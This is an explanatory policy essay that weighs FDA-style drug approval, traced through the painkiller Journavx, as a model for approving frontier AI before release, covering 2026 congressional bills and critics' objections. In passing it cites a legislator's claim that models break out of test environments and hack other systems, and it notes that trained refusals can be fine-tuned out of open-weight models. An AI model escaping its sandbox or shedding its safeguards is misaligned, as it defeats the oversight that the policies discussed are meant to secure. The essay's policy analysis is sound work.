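# Where drug approval fails, and where it holds, as a model for approving general-purpose AI

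## How drugs are approved and what kind of product an AI model is

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence and approved the drug. Since 2023, some researchers, companies and legislators have proposed something similar for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and were not built for one stated use. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for instance, asked Congress in 2023 for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complain that the debate has mostly relied on vague metaphors of this kind. This seems fair, since the FDA does many things and people who invoke it often mean different ones.

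Congress gave the agency its powers in stages, mostly after disasters, according to the AI Now Institute. A 1906 law covered labelling. In 1938, after a poisonous elixir had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required proof that drugs were safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide birth defects, it also required proof that they worked.

### One painkiller, from rats to the pharmacy

Journavx, a non-opioid painkiller made by Vertex Pharmaceuticals, is a convenient drug to follow because it is recent and much of its paperwork is public. Its active ingredient, suzetrigine, blocks a channel that nerves outside the brain use to pass on pain signals.

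Testing starts with animals, to find out what a substance damages and at what dose. Vertex's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the drug's label as of January 2025, gives some of the results. Pregnant rats lost more embryos when their exposure to the drug reached about 2.2 times the human level. Male rats stayed fertile at almost 14 times the human level. Vertex had not completed long-term cancer studies in animals when the drug went on sale, which is less surprising because people take the pill for days rather than years.

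A company needs the FDA's permission before giving a drug to a person. It files an Investigational New Drug application with its animal data, manufacturing details and plans for the human trials, and the FDA has 30 days to respond. The agency can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications. Holds are rare, according to *Step 3*, part of the FDA's public guide to clinical research. The agency's first veto is over human testing, years before the company applies to sell the drug.

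Human trials then run in three phases. Phase I tests how the body handles the drug and how much people can tolerate. It usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy, and takes several months. The drug profile *Suzetrigine, a NaV1.8 Inhibitor as a Novel Approach for Pain Therapy* describes early trials in which healthy volunteers took suzetrigine alongside other medicines. The antifungal drug itraconazole raised exposure to suzetrigine nearly fivefold, so suzetrigine's label forbids combining it with drugs that act on the body in the same way as itraconazole. The label also warns patients not to consume grapefruit.

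Phase II looks for side effects and early signs of benefit in up to several hundred people who have the condition, over months to two years. For suzetrigine, Jones and colleagues gave different doses to patients recovering from a tummy tuck or bunion surgery. Only the highest dose beat a placebo, according to the review *Beyond Opioids*, and that dose went forward. Another review, *Chasing the Wrong Door for 30 Years*, explains that researchers who test painkillers favour these two operations because the pain they cause is predictable and soon over.

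Most of the evidence for approval comes from Phase III, which typically enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. Vertex ran two main trials, one with 1,118 patients after tummy tucks and the other with 1,073 after bunion surgery. Both trials randomly assigned patients to Journavx, a placebo, or a standard combination of an opioid and acetaminophen. They were double-blind, meaning neither patients nor investigators knew who received which treatment.

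Every such trial needs an endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug works. Here patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 at intervals over 48 hours. The analysts weighted each drop from the starting score by how long it lasted, then added up the results for each patient. After tummy tucks, the total averaged 118.4 for Journavx and 70.1 for placebo. Divided by 48 hours, the difference is an average of about one point on the pain scale. After bunion surgery the advantage was smaller, roughly 0.6 of a point. Both differences were far too large to be explained by chance.

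In its two main trials, Journavx did about as well as the opioid combination after tummy tucks and clearly worse after bunion surgery (99.9 against 120.1). The FDA's decision to approve it was still normal, because a drug must work and its benefits must outweigh its harms, but it doesn't have to be the best available. In the FDA announcement of the approval, Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, then acting head of the agency's drug centre, welcomed a new class of painkiller as a chance to reduce some of the risks of opioids.

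Most candidates never get this far. According to the FDA's guide, roughly 70% of drugs in Phase I move on to the next phase, as do 33% of those in Phase II and 25–30% of those in Phase III. Multiplied together, these rates imply that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases.

Pain is easy to measure directly, but measuring survival may take years. For some diseases, the FDA therefore accepts a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or easier measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Tumour size can stand in for survival, and the level of HIV in the blood for the course of the illness. Under "accelerated approval", which is for serious diseases without good treatments, a company can sell a drug based on a surrogate that is only likely to predict benefit. The company must then keep studying the drug, and the FDA can withdraw the approval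 if later studies don't confirm the benefit.

The FDA recently changed how many trials it expects. Journavx had two trials with a placebo group, and the FDA's public guide still describes two large controlled trials as the requirement. The statute has allowed one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" since 1997 (Clinical Supply Leader, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*), and in February 2026 two senior officials announced that this would become the default. The FDA published a draft guideline in June, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The confirmatory evidence might come from trials in a related disease or from similar drugs already on the market. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks the agency may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify skipping it (*FDA Issues Revised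 Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former FDA officials were uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The change in practice may be smaller than it sounds, though. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was already one. Anyone who proposes an "FDA for AI" is therefore referring to a standard that changes over time.

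After finishing its trials, the company files a New Drug Application containing all its studies, including those with unfavorable results. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the file is complete enough to review. The review then takes six to ten months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists each review their own part, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The reviewers also check the proposed label and the manufacturing methods, which the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* lists as major concerns alongside safety and effectiveness. A senior official makes the decision. The FDA accepted the suzetrigine application for a faster "priority review" in July 2024, The Rheumatologist reported. It approved the drug on 30 January 2025,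 according to IASP's *FDA Approves Non-Opioid Treatment for Moderate to Severe Acute Pain*.

That decision depends on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its harms for its stated use. Every drug has side effects, so "safe" means only that the benefits outweigh the harms. According to the 2026 draft guideline, a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. If the evidence isn't strong enough, the FDA sends a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. The company can then run more studies, contest the decision or give up.

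The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, called the indication, which is a disease or condition in a stated group of patients. Journavx's original indication was moderate to severe acute pain in adults. The label also gives the dose, says that people with severe liver disease should avoid the drug, and warns that nobody has studied it for acute pain beyond 14 days. Doctors may prescribe a drug for other purposes, but its maker may not promote it for them. The maker must apply to the FDA even for small changes to the indication's wording. Vertex, which makes Journavx, filed a supplementary application on 5 January 2026 to have the indication mention postoperative pain, and could not make the change until it had an FDA letter dated 23 January.

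The same letter reminded Vertex of its continuing duty to report. Companies must tell the FDA about the side effects they learn of, and the FDA can require further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. Collecting evidence about harms after a product is on sale is called post-market surveillance, and it is needed because trials can miss rare side effects. In Phase III, 1,130 patients took Journavx. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case in a group that size is about 11%.

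### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell consider approval regulation the core of drug approval. A firm must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. Approval regulation requires both the testing and the decision, while several familiar kinds of regulation have only one or neither.

Under registration, a firm tells the government that it and its product exist, and then carries on. Disclosure also requires the firm to hand over information, perhaps including test results. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required this for the most powerful models until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government could read the results, but the order gave it no power to stop a release because of them. In an audit, an outsider checks the firm's work. The firm may lose customers or face lawsuits after a bad report, but the product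 stays on sale unless some other rule requires its removal.

Plain licensing of firms has the opposite gap, because the regulator can refuse a seller but doesn't require any experiment on the product. A city that issues liquor licences, for example, can turn down a bar owner, but it does not test the whisky. In debates about AI, people use "licensing" loosely for both this and approval regulation, so it helps to check which one a proposal contains.

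Joining the two powers changes how firms behave. The regulator usually demands more evidence than a firm would want for its own purposes, so firms test more, and in the way the regulator prefers. Drug companies also make much of their money from their newest products. A company that cheats on one application risks losing the goodwill it will need for the next, so even a rich and established firm has a reason to behave. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the system's cost comes from the experiments and only a small part from the agency's own decision. They also argue that the system works only under certain conditions, including that the regulator can identify the product and that somebody knows how to measure its risks.

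### From a training run to other people's products

An AI model reaches the public by a different route. Take a typical language model from a large company.

The company developing the model first collects an enormous amount of text, computer code and often images. A program with many billions of adjustable numbers then repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each attempt a procedure adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. This takes weeks or months in a data centre. The final numbers are called the weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability at the time. The developer controls the whole process, though a company that rents out the computers can see that someone is training a very large model.

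At this point the model has no indication and no obvious candidate for one. The same weights can draft a lease, find a bug in a program or explain a blood test, and the developer learns much of what they can do by trying them out. Unreleased weights are also worth stealing, because a thief who copies them has a working product, whereas a drug that failed in trials and was never sold endangers hardly anyone. For that reason Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a regulator would need a checkpoint before the training run as well as before release, much as the FDA has one before the first human trial.

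The next step is fine-tuning, further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. The developer uses it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The developer also adds safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from giving dangerous help. Some are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Others are separate software or procedures, such as filters that scan questions and answers, or checks on who may open an account.

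The developer then tests the model. In "red teaming", people deliberately try to provoke harmful or unexpected behaviour. In elicitation, they try to bring out the most a model can do, since a model that fails at a task when asked casually may succeed with better instructions or tools. Some developers and researchers want to gather the findings in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside testers may take part in the tests, but the developer normally decides how much they see.

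Who controls a model after release depends on how the developer releases it. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The provider keeps the weights, can watch for misuse, and can change the model or switch it off within hours. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines. The download doesn't include the provider's filters and account checks, so the new holder would have to rebuild them. The refusals trained into the model are part of the weights, but the new holder can remove them with further fine-tuning.

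In both cases, other companies now build on the model. They put it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A start-up might connect a hosted model to a law firm's files and sell it as a contract reviewer. If the scaffold lets the model carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems, the result is an agent. Someone else might fine-tune an open-weight model on medical records and publish the resulting derivative model, which a third party can modify again. Carpenter and Ezell point out that each of these changes can alter the risks. The firms making these changes often know less about the model than its developer does, and have less money and expertise for testing it.

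Drug regulators work hard to prevent this kind of drift. Kweder, an FDA official quoted in the agency's account of drug review, says companies have to show that the product they will market is the same one they tested.

### The two products side by side

| | Journavx | A general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One molecule in a 50 mg tablet | Weights, plus any safeguards and scaffold around them |
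| Use | Acute pain in adults, as the label states | Open-ended; customers and users decide |
| Tester | Vertex, under trial plans the FDA has reviewed | Mainly the developer; outsiders where it lets them in |
| Seller | Vertex, through pharmacies and hospitals | Hosted: the provider and firms that build on the model. Open-weight: often nobody, since the download is free |
| User | A patient with a prescription | Anyone with an account or a copy |
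| Person harmed | Mostly the patient who took it | The user, or someone who never touched the model |
| Way of withdrawal | The FDA ends the approval and suppliers pull the stock | Hosted: the provider switches it off. Open-weight: no order reaches every copy |

The two columns differ in every row, but some differences strengthen the case for drug-style approval of AI while others complicate it. Open-weight models cannot be recalled, so regulators would lack one of the FDA's most useful tools, which makes a check before release more valuable. Open-ended use makes that check harder to design. Neither difference settles who should have to prove what, or whether somebody should collect reports of harm after release. Each part of the comparison has to be tested separately, because a mismatch in one part does not necessarily rule out the others.

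## The case for approving AI models before release, as drugs are

Supporters of drug-style approval want compulsory testing of frontier models and a regulator with the power to veto their release. The idea predates ChatGPT. In a 2017 law review article, "An FDA for Algorithms", the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by complexity and danger and keep the riskiest off the market until their makers had shown they were safe. Tutt, whose examples included self-driving cars, thought lawsuits and criminal law would work poorly for machines whose mistakes were hard to predict or explain.

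Gary Marcus made the comparison with drugs before the Senate in May 2023, asking for a safety review before a model's wide release and an agency that could recall products afterwards. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency to license the most capable models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for approving frontier models, lists Altman among the public supporters of approval regulation, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND. The list may slightly overstate support for approval regulation, because people use the word "licensing" loosely.

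Approval before release has supporters in both American parties. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's top economic adviser, said developers should release models once they had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". He later distanced himself from the idea of a new agency, which leaves open who would approve the models. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern neural networks, also called for FDA-style approval.

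### Why supporters want a veto

Supporters start from harms that cannot be undone. *Certified Safe* cites bioweapons built with a model's help and powerful models that people cannot control. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks how anyone would "recall bytes" (Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*). Even a recall of physical goods can come too late. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve Elixir Sulfanilamide, the poisonous medicine that led to the 1938 law. They recovered 234 gallons, but by then more than a hundred people had died. If a product can do harm before it is recalled, the regulator's best chance to act is before it is sold.

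A model's developer knows it better than anyone outside the company, but also earns money by releasing it. Javorsky quotes a researcher who left OpenAI's safety team in 2024 and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Even careful executives have a reason to limit testing, because spending three extra months on it gives their rivals three months of sales. A rule that binds every company removes most of that disadvantage. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made a similar point in 2023 about a pause in AI development, saying he saw no effective way to do it without governments.

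If a company can't sell a drug without safety tests, it gains little by cutting corners on them. Javorsky goes further and credits the FDA with turning a race to the bottom among drug companies into a race to the top, partly by requiring new drugs to be at least as good as existing treatments. The FDA has no such requirement, as its approval of Journavx shows, but the argument for approval doesn't depend on it.

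The case for a veto, rather than an invitation to share results, is that companies may skip safety tests or refuse outside evaluation when these are voluntary. Before S.E. Massengill shipped Elixir Sulfanilamide, its laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but didn't run a basic toxicity test, which would have exposed the poison. The law didn't require one. Javorsky sees a similar weakness in the AI Safety Institute that Britain set up to evaluate frontier models. It had no power to demand access, and by April 2024 Google DeepMind was reportedly the only major developer to have agreed to an evaluation.

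That example is out of date. Later in 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so a veto is not the only way to get evidence. But outside testers had no authority to stop a developer from limiting their time with a model, withholding the version they most wanted to see, or releasing the model regardless of what they found.

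Thalidomide is a better example for the supporters. The sedative was on sale in dozens of countries when an application to sell it in the United States reached Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, in 1960. Kelsey had seen reports of nerve damage in long-term users and thought the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. Nobody had yet connected the drug with birth defects. The American licensee made dozens of visits to press for approval, but Kelsey would not approve the drug, and in 1961 reports of severely disabled newborns began to arrive from Europe. Javorsky gives an estimate of at least 10,000 children with severe physical defects.

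Kelsey could hold up the drug without predicting its harm, because the company had not shown it to be safe. This is probably the best reason for putting the burden of proof on developers, since nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a frontier model. But the delay protected Americans because people elsewhere were already taking the drug, and the harm to them revealed its danger. If a developer holds a model back everywhere while a regulator decides, there will be no such evidence from other countries, and any danger will have to be found through testing.

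Opponents reply that nobody yet knows how to run such tests. Supporters answer that the science will develop once a regulator demands the evidence. The 1962 law required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that their drugs worked, and the industry and the FDA then had to design the trials, hire the staff and set the standards.

The history only partly supports this. British researchers had published a randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in 1948, so in 1962 Congress was requiring every company to use a method that some researchers already had. The toxicity test that Massengill hadn't run in 1937 also existed at the time. AI testing may not have an equally dependable method ready for wider use, and if it doesn't, a legal demand for evidence could produce a lot of paperwork but little knowledge. *Certified Safe* accepts some of this, since it calls for, among other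 things, urgent work on better evaluation techniques before any approval regime begins.

### A design borrowed from aircraft

Most calls for an "FDA for AI" don't explain how approval would work. *Certified Safe* describes the process step by step, though it borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each type of aircraft.

The process would cover any model whose planned training run exceeds a high computing threshold. Before training, the developer would apply for a "Training Authorization". The application would describe the model, set out a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities will develop, and commit the developer to safety and security measures that the regulator can verify. Carpenter and Ezell raised the idea of this kind of early checkpoint because of the risk of theft. It would also cover a company that uses the model internally long before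 any public release.

During training, the regulator would monitor progress and write a "certification basis", a list of everything the model must satisfy before release. The developer would plan experiments to test each item and run them after training, and the regulator would check the results against the list. A model that satisfied the whole list would get a deployment card stating the legal conditions of its release, much like a drug's label, plus instructions for keeping it safe after release.

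A major difference from drug approval is that *Certified Safe* asks only for proof of safety and leaves customers to judge whether a model is useful. Since 1962, Congress has also required proof that a drug works, so Vertex had to show that Journavx relieved pain. Without that requirement, the regulator doesn't have to decide what a general-purpose model is for.

*Certified Safe* makes a reasonable case that the process is practical. Frontier models cost so much to train that the regulator would have few to examine, and developers already build them in a fairly standard sequence. The paper also acknowledges several difficulties. Someone has to write a complete list of requirements and devise a reliable experiment for each one. A computation threshold may cover harmless models, and a developer might secretly use an uncertified model internally.

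It cites American commercial aviation's impressive safety record of two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA had certified the type after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees. The FAA's requirements also draw on many decades of crash investigations, and an AI regulator would start with much less evidence about past failures.

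### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would turn parts of this argument into law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three are the same in outline. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

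How closely each proposal resembles drug approval depends partly on what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for the FDA to approve the drug.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act follows the later rule in that developers could not release an advanced model without approval. Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues regard the approval requirement as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. On the central question of permission, the Act is the closest of the three to the FDA. But Schiff's argument draws more on social media than on medicine. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026)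 wrote that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves once already, and had failed.

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Maloy would put the burden of proof on companies, saying they should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Jacobs said in the same statement that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

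A check at release comes too late if a model causes trouble while it is still inside the company. The SAFE draft would therefore place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before the companies use them internally and before they sell them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. This power is closer to the FDA's 1938 power to object than to MONITOR's rule, but it would come with far more inspection, since the FDA doesn't station staff in companies' laboratories to run trials.

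Two other parts of the draft go beyond drug approval. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. And the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models build their successors. The FDA has no comparable power, since it judges each drug as it arrives and doesn't limit how quickly a company finds the next one. The draft's timetable is its weak point, because although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

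Unlike the FDA, none of the three proposals leaves the decisive testing to the company. MONITOR and the third proposal, FRONTIER, would rely on outside assessors called independent verification organisations. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology commented on an earlier blueprint that also assumed private assessors. The institute suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than an entirely new industry of assessors. That favours the SAFE draft, but its release gate depends on CAISI's ability to keep up with every new model. If CAISI had a veto but too few testers, it would either delay every model or approve models without adequate testing.

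The FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, requires the least of developers. The revised version she outlined on 19 November contains no binding federal safety standards. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

The July version, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, spelled out how the power to block would work, and parts of it resemble drug law. The largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an outside assessor. The assessor would judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh it (Office of Representative Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*). The FDA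 also weighs benefits against risks, but it does so for a drug's stated use, which makes the judgment manageable. An assessor would have to weigh everything a general-purpose model might be good for against the chance of an incident that kills or seriously injures 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

The July bill text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also excluded risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. The assessor would therefore look at the risk the model adds, somewhat as a trial compares a drug with a placebo.

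Unlike a drug company seeking FDA approval, though, a developer under the July version did not have to apply for anything before release. To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary had to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and even a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. An official who doubted a model's safety would have had to prove the danger before stopping it, whereas Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market by pointing to gaps in the company's evidence.

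## The case against requiring approval for AI models

Critics of drug-style approval think a compulsory check before release would do more harm than it prevented. Many of them work at think tanks that favour free markets. Thierer and Chilson (2023) set out much of the case in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, soon after the 2023 Senate hearing. Critics made it again in 2026, when Hassett compared AI models to FDA drugs.

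### A tool with no single use

A general-purpose model has no specific intended use for a regulator to judge, as a drug does. Thierer and Chilson describe AI as a general form of computation whose risks in policing have little in common with its risks in music. Dozens of agencies already have the expertise to judge particular uses. A single agency with authority over all those uses would regulate the whole economy, and they say it would become a "shadow legislator".

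Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, adds that testers can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on what people ask it, which could be almost anything. Even developers cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Lyons therefore expects a government certificate to provide "at most a false sense of security".

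These are good reasons not to copy the FDA's benefit-risk judgment. They are weaker arguments against a check limited to a few extreme dangers, such as a model helping someone make a nerve agent. If developers can't foresee how a model will fail, there is reason both to distrust the certificate and to be careful about releasing the model.

### The cost of waiting

A regulator can cause deaths by approving a harmful product or by delaying a good one. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 follow-up to Thierer and Chilson's piece, uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for patients who die while a useful treatment awaits approval. Its main example is propranolol, a beta blocker used to treat heart conditions and high blood pressure. The FDA first approved propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took years more to approve it for high blood pressure. The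 essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

Drug regulators get most of their blame for approving harmful drugs. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s. Schmidt said he could not find any congressional hearing in the agency's history into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking its approvals had been so frequent that the agency had not tried to count them. People injured by a drug can testify, but deaths from the lack of one mostly show up only in statistics, which gives a cautious official a reason to ask for another study.

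The bias weakens when people know what a delay is keeping from them. In 1988 that knowledge led more than a thousand AIDS patients and activists to protest outside the FDA's headquarters. A frontier developer would also know what it was waiting for, and could afford lobbyists, so an AI regulator would probably hear more complaints about delay than Schmidt did.

Delaying a general-purpose model would affect many uses at once. The 2026 essay mentions reading medical scans, matching patients to clinical trials and finding security flaws. Security is the hardest case, because the same ability serves attackers and defenders. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) points out that criminals already exploit insecure code and outdated systems without advanced AI. If a regulator holds back a model that could find those weaknesses, the weaknesses stay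 open for longer.

But a regulator could delay the public release of a model without keeping it from defenders. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model from the public after its own tests showed that the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. It gave access to a small group of firms, including Amazon and Google, so that they could improve their defences. Lyons presents this as evidence that developers will police themselves, but regulators could equally require the same arrangement while they review a model.

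Delaying a product for testing is worthwhile if the testing is expected to prevent more deaths than the delay causes. Suppose a new product would save 1,000 lives in its first year but has a 2% chance of a hidden defect, which a year of testing would certainly reveal in time for the maker to fix it. Waiting would lead to 1,000 deaths that the product would have prevented. If the defect would kill 10,000 people, immediate release would cause an average of 200 deaths, so release is better. If it would kill a million, immediate release would cause an average of 20,000 deaths, so waiting is better. The two choices are equal if the defect would kill 50,000 people.

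The break-even point also depends on the quality of the test, rising to 500,000 deaths if a year of testing would reveal the defect only one time in ten. People who disagree about requiring approval for AI models often disagree about these inputs, and nobody has good figures for them.

### Peltzman's attempt to measure it

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman attempted this kind of calculation for the 1962 drug law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) reports his estimate that the law cut the number of new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) from 41 a year to 16. Introductions also fell by 54% relative to Britain.

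Losing those drugs would have done no harm if they didn't work, so Peltzman checked whether doctors had been wasting money on them. If advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs would have started high and fallen as doctors learned how well the drugs worked. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. By Seidman's account, he put the savings on ineffective drugs at about $100 million a year. He weighed that against $300–400 million in losses from fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

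Peltzman was more tentative about safety. He thought the law had neither prevented much harm so far nor blocked any extraordinary advance. Still, he suspected people would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

At Senate hearings that year, FDA officials objected that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline, and he later replied that the agency's list of important drugs rested on subjective judgments. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, made the better objection that doctors often prescribe badly. If they never discover that a drug is useless, its sales hold up and it counts as a success under Peltzman's method.

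Nelson also demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two more beta blockers. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain and the United States drug by drug. He concluded that Britain had gained from getting effective medicines sooner, with little added harm from side effects. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau conceded that some drugs sold only abroad were potential improvements, and said that any lag was an inevitable result of the law's standards. The delay was real, but the overall harm it caused is much less certain. An economist on the staff of a federal review panel thought the evidence could not support a firm judgment about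 the law's effect on consumers.

Critics of the 1962 law also dispute that thalidomide showed the need for it. Kelsey held the drug back using powers the FDA already had, and an article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believe thalidomide would have passed even the 1962 rules. But the law did close a gap that had let about 20,000 Americans receive thalidomide as an "experimental" drug with almost no government supervision. Ten of their babies were born with deformities.

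Some of the FDA's slowness came from a lack of money. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for reviews. The median approval time for standard applications fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (Katz 2007). Mulligan cites research finding that consumers gained from the reforms with little loss of safety. An AI regulator would need similar resources, but *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026) puts CAISI's budget at only $15 million.

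### What buyers learn from approval

Peltzman thought the 1962 law left doctors with less information, because it restricted what companies could claim. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, argue that approval can have the opposite effect. In their mathematical model, neither the firm nor the regulator knows exactly how good a product is. The firm can pay for up to two experiments, with public results, before it applies. The regulator's higher standard leads to extra testing, so some weak products never reach the market and buyers know more about the rest. Buyers become more willing to try a new product and quicker to switch to a better one, so a barrier to entry can increase use. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff acknowledge that the model leaves out many of the costs of approval, so it can't show that approval is worthwhile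 overall.

Katz makes a similar argument from history. In the late nineteenth century most medicines did not work, and makers of the few useful ones struggled to distinguish themselves from quacks. FDA approval gives customers a reason to believe an honest company's claims, a benefit that Katz says most cost-benefit studies have left out. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a direct reply to Peltzman, adds that if no one judges the quality of trials, cheap and poor ones drive out expensive good ones.

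A hospital that cannot test an AI model itself might also buy one sooner if a trusted regulator had examined it. But the bills in Congress focus on catastrophic risks, and a certificate that a model won't help build a bioweapon doesn't show whether it reads scans accurately. Limiting the check to extreme dangers makes it easier to run but loses much of this benefit.

### Large companies and political pressure

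A large developer can pay for lawyers and withstand a few months' delay more easily than a start-up can. Lyons notes that economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, since established firms often welcome rules that keep out competitors. Thierer and Chilson predict regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The AI Now Institute, which sees more promise in the FDA model, shares this worry.

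Legislators can protect small developers by exempting them, as the July FRONTIER bill did with its multibillion-dollar thresholds. The risk of industry capturing the regulator is harder to remove. In the 1970s, FDA scientists complained that their superiors harassed them when they questioned new drugs. A federal investigation found in 1977 that managers had pushed aside reviewers who were adversarial toward companies, sometimes unlawfully. But it also found that the industry did not dominate the agency. The managers, appointed under President Nixon, had decided for themselves that the FDA should approve drugs more readily. This does not fit a simple theory of capture, but it shows that new officials can change an agency's standards without a change in the law.

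Political control is the larger fear in the 2026 essays. Castro writes that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have looked very different if the government could have held up all the company's commercial releases. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could demand concessions in return for approval, starting with reasonable ones.

Yet a government can pressure developers without any approval law. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026), an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes FDA-style approval but concedes that the informal system that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in 2026 might be worse. Under a system created by Congress, officials would have to give public reasons, hear appeals and stay within defined powers. The fear of political abuse is therefore as much a reason to legislate carefully as a reason to reject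 approval.

### Whether a model is speech

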